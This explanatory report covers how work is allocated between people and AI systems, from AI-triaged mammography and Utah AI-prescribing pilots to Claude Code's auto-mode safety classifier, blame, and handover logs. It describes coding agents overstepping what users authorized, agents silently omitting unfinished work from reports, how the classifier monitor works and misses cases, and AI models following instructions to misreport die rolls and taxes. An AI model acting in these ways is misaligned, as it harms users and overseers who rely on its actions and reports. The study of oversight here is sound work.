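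The experiments did not test the effect of receiving only the cases a machine cannot do. Everyone in the third group of the first experiment classified all 100 images, easy and hard, without knowing which answers would count. Someone who gets only hard cases may find the work more interesting, as Fügener and colleagues suggest, but may also tire sooner or lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that people lose control when the AI decides what to delegate.

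### Breast screening: an AI score decides how many people look

The MASAI trial has since tested this kind of allocation on a large scale in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, at least one radiologist read each mammogram in the trial, and a risk score from an AI determined whether a second would read it too. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

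Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Their rate is the best available measure of what a system misses, because these cancers are diagnosed whether or not anyone checked the cases the system treated as low-risk.

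| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. HealthDay (2026) describes the interval cancer rate as non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. ecancer reports that AI-supported screening reduced later diagnoses by 12 percent, but with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The evidence for better detection is stronger. epocrates reports that the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive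 breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier results from the same trial in which radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading.

These results show that the whole arrangement works at least as well as double reading, but they do not isolate the effect of the allocation rule. The AI removed the second reader from low-risk cases and also gave the remaining reader marks to look at. The marks may have prevented more misses than removing the second reader caused, so a hospital that adopted the scores without the marks could not rely on the trial.

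A low score also means that no colleague will catch what the radiologist overlooks, as one might under double reading. The radiologist therefore needs to know that nobody else will read the case, just as a controller needs to know who is handling a conflict.

### Prescribing in Utah: a schedule decides what physicians check

In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule for checking the results:

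| Stage | Which prescriptions physicians check | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | All, with two physicians reviewing each one independently | Before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | All | Afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A 10 percent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Afterwards |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

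In the first two stages, physicians check every prescription regardless of the AI's confidence, so a confident wrong answer gets the same scrutiny as any other. In MASAI, by contrast, a cancer that wrongly received a low score was not checked by a second reader. Physicians also know from the schedule, in advance, what they are responsible for checking. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol, so no party can change the protocol itself without the others knowing.

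In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said that clinicians take over when patients need medicines that are not applied to the skin or are not getting the results they want. Referring patients with disappointing results is a useful safeguard because those results can reveal a mistake the AI did not recognize.

The thresholds for moving on are weaker than they appear. If physicians agree with exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent, and if none of 500 does, as high as 0.6 percent. This uncertainty is reasonable to accept for acne creams because they seldom cause serious harm. Conditions are stricter in a similar Utah pilot, in which a company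 called Legion renews prescriptions and watches for signs such as suicidality and mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wrote before the acne pilot began, criticizes pilots of this kind because physicians' involvement diminishes as they proceed, until review is episodic instead of continuous. In the acne pilot's last stage, physicians will review one in ten prescriptions, and the rest only if the patient has a problem. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of another pilot, which renews prescriptions, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. They were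 the company's own physicians and the sample was small, but if that rate persisted without review, the AI would renew about one prescription in eleven that a physician would have questioned.

A designer can use both scores and schedules. Scores direct people to the cases that seem to need their attention, and people also review a random sample of the rest to test whether the scores are right. The sample can shrink as evidence accumulates, but it should never drop to zero, because the patients, the model and the physicians can all change.

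### Coding agents: from asking every time to asking rarely

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits them and runs commands to work on a software project. It needs a rule for which actions to take itself and which to refer to the user. Asking before each action is assisted explicit allocation with approval. This was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, until August 2026.

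Developers soon found that users approved nearly every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 percent, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent. A high rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice the harmful ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which did not run if the tester approved it.

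Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, of which the classifier missed six.

The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but that would not explain why they got worse as the requests accumulated. With repeated requests, people learn to expect that the answer is yes, and each approval becomes weaker evidence of what the user wants. This is the same complacency seen in the earlier experiments, and it means that a system can keep asking for approval after the person has stopped exercising control. It also weakens the case for continuous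 review in medicine, unless someone tests whether the reviewers would catch a bad prescription.

Users also found ways to stop the requests. By June 2026, about half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and Anthropic found that nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A designer comparing a system that always asks with one that rarely asks should therefore account for users who will switch off the constant requests.

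Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. A plan is more worth their attention because they can judge it against what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little out of context. Similarly, the controllers who used AMANDA cared about which aircraft should go behind which, but could leave the angle of the turn to the machine.

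### How the agent now decides when to ask

Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used a mode in which the system decides what to refer to the user. In general terms, it sorts actions by the harm they could do:

1. Actions that only read or search run without a check.
2. Edits inside the project also run, because the user can review and undo them later.
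3. A separate model, the classifier, examines everything else. It looks for actions that are destructive or hard to reverse, or that affect things outside the project, and judges whether the user authorized them.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

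The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence it. After a needless block, the agent usually only has to try again, so it is reasonable for the classifier to block actions without consulting anyone. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones.

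The classifier also let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few examples, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Function delegation has the same weakness, because the machine must infer how much authority comes with an outline of a solution.

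Results from actual use also favour the classifier, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own modes, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions that affect important live systems.

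As users gain experience, they move from approving actions to supervising them. CFA UK summarizes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so the agent itself handed back much of the work that returned to people. This helps only if the agent recognizes when it needs help, and users cannot tell how often it failed to ask when it should have.

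### When the agent is blocked and does not mention it

An agent can also return work to the user without asking. This happens when an obstacle, such as a missing file, stops part of the work and the agent's final report doesn't mention it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to update the prices in three spreadsheets. The agent cannot find the third, updates the other two, and reports that the prices are up to date. Updating the third is now the user's job, but the user has no reason to think so. This silent shift of work from the agent to the user is more dangerous than one in the opposite direction. Permission requests would not prevent it, because the agent has taken no action that needs permission. A classifier that detects only harmful actions would not prevent it either.

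The designer can make the omission harder by having the agent list each item in the original request as done, not done or done differently, with the reason. Software should compare this list with a record of what happened, for example by checking whether all three files changed. The ownership test for controllers also works here. A tester can remove one of the files before the agent starts, let the user read the agent's final report, and then ask the user what they still have to do.

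## Assigning responsibility and recording who had control

If a coding agent leaves a price spreadsheet out of date and does not mention it, someone still has to answer for the wrong prices. Hoc and Debernard held that a designer can give a machine authority, the power to act or decide, but never responsibility, the duty to answer for the outcome. Every activity therefore needs a named person who answers for it, even while a machine is doing it.

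Making someone responsible for an activity does not give them any influence over the result. A person can fairly be held responsible only if they know the activity is theirs, can affect it, and have time to do so. In the implicit mode of the first SPECTRA trials, controllers were legally responsible for conflicts that they could not take back from the computer.

Someone must also be responsible for the decision to move the activity. The operator makes that decision under explicit allocation, but under implicit allocation the people who chose the trigger made it, perhaps months earlier. If a computer takes over handling conflicts between aircraft whenever a controller's estimated workload passes 80 percent, the organization should name the person who approved that limit, as well as the controller responsible for the traffic.

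### Counting the functions a pilot answers for but does not perform

In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, NASA-funded work from 2006 to 2010, Eric Johnson measured the mismatch between authority and responsibility in two ways. (He is not the Johnson who wrote the 2025 review of adaptive automation.) He counted the functions that the automation performs while the pilot is responsible for the outcome, and the monitoring actions that these mismatches create. A pilot who is responsible for the route but is not flying it has to keep checking it.

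Johnson applied the first measure to four ways of dividing the work of descent and approach. The last column shows the measure recalculated assuming the pilot is responsible for everything the automation does.

| Allocation | Functions the automation performs and the pilot answers for | Johnson's count | Count if the pilot answers for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly manual | None | 0 | 3 |
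| Mixed | Following the waypoints | 1 | 4 |
| Mostly automated | Waypoints and vertical profile | 2 | 5 |
| Highly automated | Waypoints, vertical profile and communication with air traffic control | 3 | 6 |

The two counts differ because Johnson treated the autopilot as responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, on the grounds that it was certified for those tasks. Hoc and Debernard's position rules out treating the autopilot as responsible. One could instead hold the manufacturer responsible for certified functions, but then the allocation should name the manufacturer.

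Johnson then ran 360 simulated flights with a computer model of a pilot that could do at most 3, 7 or 50 things at once. Mismatches created the most monitoring work in the two most automated allocations. When the model pilot reached its limit, it dropped this monitoring, which left the pilot responsible for functions that nobody was watching. However, Johnson had given most monitoring a lower priority than other work, so the simulation shows what happens if busy pilots stop monitoring first, but isn't evidence that real pilots do so.

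The count is also a poor guide to total work. When the model pilot had room for 50 tasks, the mixed allocation required an average of 902 actions per flight, compared with 543 for the highly automated allocation and 773 for the mostly manual one. A designer can use the count to find where someone must monitor, but then has to check that the person will have time to do it.

### When the operator takes the blame

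In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people can blame an operator for something the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots, with an alarm to signal the change, and the flight computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. French investigators cited the crew's responses as well as faults in system feedback and training, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already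 knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 followed a similar pattern. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and managers had put off repairs to a pipe that kept clogging. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

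Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerized radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that the story became public only after months of inquiry. The operators at Three Mile Island and on flight 447 had some information and some power to act, which made it easier to blame them.

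One reason to be careful with vetoes is that an operator who has too little time to object has little real control but will appear to have consented. That operator may therefore be blamed more than one with no veto.

Elish chose cases that illustrate the idea, and studied public perceptions of blame more than legal judgments, so the article does not show how often this happens. The operators in the two accidents also made mistakes. Investigators should still ask whether the operators knew what they had to do, and had the means and time to do it, before deciding how much to blame them.

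### Pressing the button without feeling in control

Explicit allocation should help with this problem, because the person who hands over an activity does so knowingly and by choice. But a clear record that someone delegated an activity doesn't show that they still feel responsible for it or will check it.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested how people's sense of control changes as automation increases. Thirteen people with no particular expertise in flying supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared in its path, avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At each of the next three levels, the computer took over one more step, starting with the choice of heading and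 ending with the button. Each participant did nine trials at each level.

The researchers measured participants' sense of control in two ways. After each trial, participants estimated the delay between the command being engaged and a message showing whether it had resolved the conflict. People tend to perceive a shorter delay between an action and its effect when the action is their own, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of control. After each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

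On both measures, participants felt less in control with each increase in automation. The third level matters most for allocation because the computer chose and entered the heading, but nothing happened until the participant pressed the button. Participants formally had final approval, as in assisted explicit allocation with approval, but they felt less in control than when they entered a computer-chosen heading themselves.

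The participants were partly right to feel less in control, since they were doing less. Berberian and colleagues did not test whether those who felt less in control checked less or were less willing to accept blame. But *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) cites research that links felt control to feelings of responsibility and regret. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people also felt less agency when they ordered another person to act than when they acted themselves. Similarly, radar controllers in the second SPECTRA trials seemed to feel less responsible for conflicts that others had allocated.

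### Making people answer for their checking

If automation weakens people's sense of responsibility, an organization might try to restore it by telling them they will have to justify their work. Psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues studied this as a remedy for *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

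| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall, but students who had it missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without it. They also followed most of its wrong recommendations, and all but one student followed at least one, although checking the gauges would have revealed the errors.

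In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports the same effect, and adds that becoming more proficient with AI does not reliably reduce the bias. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an automated aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors unless they were accountable for their performance.

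The result for professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots more accountable in a flight simulator. This had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already answer for their flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But that comparison was not part of the original design, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

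Naming a responsible person in a procedure is therefore unlikely to achieve much. An organization would do better to tell operators which decisions they must be able to justify, and then ask them about some of those decisions. Even this works only if operators have time to check. If a busy pilot drops monitoring in the way Johnson's model assumes, knowing they may have to explain it later will not free up any attention.

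### Delegating a job and its dishonesty

Experiments on cheating provide the clearest case of deliberate delegation failing to keep people answerable. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

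In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** they specified what the machine should report for each number.
- **Training data:** they chose one of three sets of example reports, from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player.
- **Goals:** they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

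A second study, with 801 people, was the same except that those in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

| How people made their reports | Share who were honest (both studies) |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine rules | About 75% |
| Chose training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal | About 15% |

All the delegation was explicit, and the results were much the same whether people chose to delegate or had to. The results depended more on how people gave the instructions. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to specify the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine. Köbis and colleagues argue that vaguer instructions make it easier to cheat without feeling dishonest.

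The 15 percent figure needs careful interpretation because the methods offered different numbers of choices. Only one of the dial's seven positions made accuracy the sole goal. If only that position counted as honest, people who set the dial at random would appear honest about 14 percent of the time. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, but random settings would affect that comparison too. The fall from 95 to 75 percent is harder to explain this way because people who wrote rules had complete control over what the machine reported.

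In later studies, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, for either a person or an AI model. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for people and those written for models. Across this task and one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing, while the AI models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating most, and general reminders about honesty did less. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

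Handing work to a person adds someone who might refuse it, which handing it to a machine may not do. The wording of the instruction therefore matters in function delegation. A controller who tells the machine to put one aircraft behind another makes the intended action clear. If the instruction is to "keep delays down", the machine could do something the controller would not have ordered, and the controller could deny having ordered it. A record of the delegation should include the instruction as well as the time.

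### How the law divides responsibility

Laws on automated driving have gone furthest in dealing with handovers, because an accident may depend on whether the car or the driver was in control a few seconds earlier.

| Rules | Who answers while the machine is in control | What the rules require about records |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Left to national law | The car records each activation, deactivation and request to take over |
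| German Road Traffic Act | The person who switched on the system still counts as the driver | The car stores the time and position of each change of control |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the authorised vehicle, for how it drives | The authorities can require data as a condition of authorisation |
| EU AI Act | Providers and organizations that use the system have separate duties | High-risk systems log events automatically |
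| EASA guidance | People keep oversight | Developers document how tasks are allocated |

**UN Regulation 157** covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's constant attention. The driver must switch the system on deliberately. When it needs to hand back control, it issues a request and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, it brings the car to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. The car must record these events with the reason, date and time, along with emergency manoeuvres and any override by the driver. It records times in whole seconds, but the order of events within a second must be recoverable, which can matter if a driver grabs the wheel just before a crash.

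German law requires cars with such systems to store the time and position whenever control changes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The keeper of the car must give the data to people who need them for a claim after an accident. The data are normally deleted after six months, or after three years if there was an accident. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but must stay ready to take over when the system asks or when it is obvious that they should. Some mismatch between responsibility and control remains, because a driver may have to answer for missing an "obvious" problem that the system did not announce.

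**The UK Act** transfers more of the responsibility along with control. While an authorised system drives, the person in the driving seat is called the *user-in-charge* and generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator instead. The user still has other duties, such as insurance. If the system demands that the user take over, the immunity lasts until the period for responding ends, whether or not the user has taken control. The demand therefore has to be noticeable and leave enough time, or the user could become responsible for driving without knowing it. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

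All three regimes deal mainly with systems that a person switches on. They give less guidance on systems that take control on their own, like the backup steering in the distracted-driving experiment.

**The EU AI Act** is broader and contains little about individual handovers. High-risk systems, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency, must log events automatically, and both the provider and the organization using the system must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The organization must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let these people override or stop it and help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Skitka's results suggest that awareness will not be enough, because her students knew that the aid made mistakes and followed it anyway.

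As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems with listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers need to check the amended text before relying on either set of dates. For cars, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to vehicle-approval law.

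The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to addressing the choice between fixed and changing allocation. Veyrié and colleagues explain that its 2024 concept paper on AI separates systems with a division of tasks set in advance from those that can change it in real time. Systems of the second kind, which EASA calls Level 2B, must also maintain communication and a shared picture of the situation between human and machine. This is sensible because a changing division has to be visible as it changes, while a fixed one can go in a manual. The concept paper is guidance and does not settle who is liable after an accident.

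### What a handover log can settle

Suppose a controller has given the conflict between AFR124 and BAW456 to a computer. A third aircraft then blocks the turn the computer had planned, and it has no other solution. At 14:07:20 the two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. The log reads:

| Time | Activity | From | To | Who started it | Notice | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
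| 14:02:10 | Resolve AFR124/BAW456 | Radar controller | Computer | Radar controller | Labels turn blue | Not needed |
| 14:04:00 | Accept incoming flights | Radar controller | Computer | Computer (load 84%, limit 80%) | Tone and message | None |
| 14:06:30 | Resolve AFR124/BAW456 | Computer | Radar controller (requested) | Computer (no solution) | Voice and flashing labels | None |
| 14:06:40 | Resolve AFR124/BAW456 | Computer | Either controller (requested) | Computer (no reply) | Alert on planning controller's screen | Planning controller clicks "seen" at 14:06:46 |
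| 14:07:05 | Resolve AFR124/BAW456 | Computer | Radar controller | Radar controller | Labels turn green | Radar controller clicks on the pair |

The log can settle several disputes. If the radar controller says that the computer took the conflict without being asked, the first line contradicts this. If the supplier says that the controller had the conflict throughout the final minute, the last line shows that the computer had it until 15 seconds before the aircraft came too close. If the planning controller says that no alert appeared, the fourth line shows that someone at that workstation clicked on the alert.

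Someone who read only the last line might conclude that the radar controller was at fault because they were in control at the end, and in this way a log can help to create a moral crumple zone. To avoid that mistake, an investigator has to compare the times in the log with how long the job takes. Suppose a controller needs 10 seconds to understand the conflict and choose a turn and 10 seconds to give the order by radio, and the aircraft needs 20 seconds to move far enough. That makes 40 seconds, so someone had to accept the conflict by 14:06:40. The radar controller accepted it 25 seconds after that, too late to prevent the incident.

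The same calculation shows that the computer should have been designed to alert both controllers at once. It waited ten seconds before alerting the planning controller, and by then nobody could have resolved the conflict. The computer kept responsibility for the conflict until someone accepted it, but this did not help because it had no solution.

Other disputes need different evidence:

- **Did the radar controller hear the voice?** The log shows that the system played it. A recording of the radio might show that a pilot was speaking at the same time.
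- **Did "seen" mean that the planning controller had taken charge?** Only a procedure written beforehand can settle this. Without one, each controller could reasonably have expected the other to act.
- **Should the computer have known sooner?** This requires a replay of the traffic and the version of the software that was running.
- **Was it reasonable to delegate the conflict at 14:02:10?** This depends on what the controller could see then, and on what the training had taught them about the computer's limits.

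The log would be more useful if it also recorded the instruction that came with each delegation, the time left to act at each handover, and the reason for each change that the system started. CODA's design already provides for recording these reasons. Veyrié and colleagues propose to log which measure crossed which threshold, so that an investigator can check whether the system followed its rule.

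One of CODA's measures is an estimate of the controller's mental state. If a log records that a controller seemed tired at 14:04, an employer could use this against the controller, even though the estimate may be wrong and the employer's own roster may have caused the tiredness. An organization should agree with its operators in advance who may see such data and for what purpose.

A log also contains only the changes that the software detects. An agent that skips a missing spreadsheet without registering it as unfinished work will not log a handover to the user. Investigators therefore need access to the file history as well as the log, even if the supplier prefers to keep both private.
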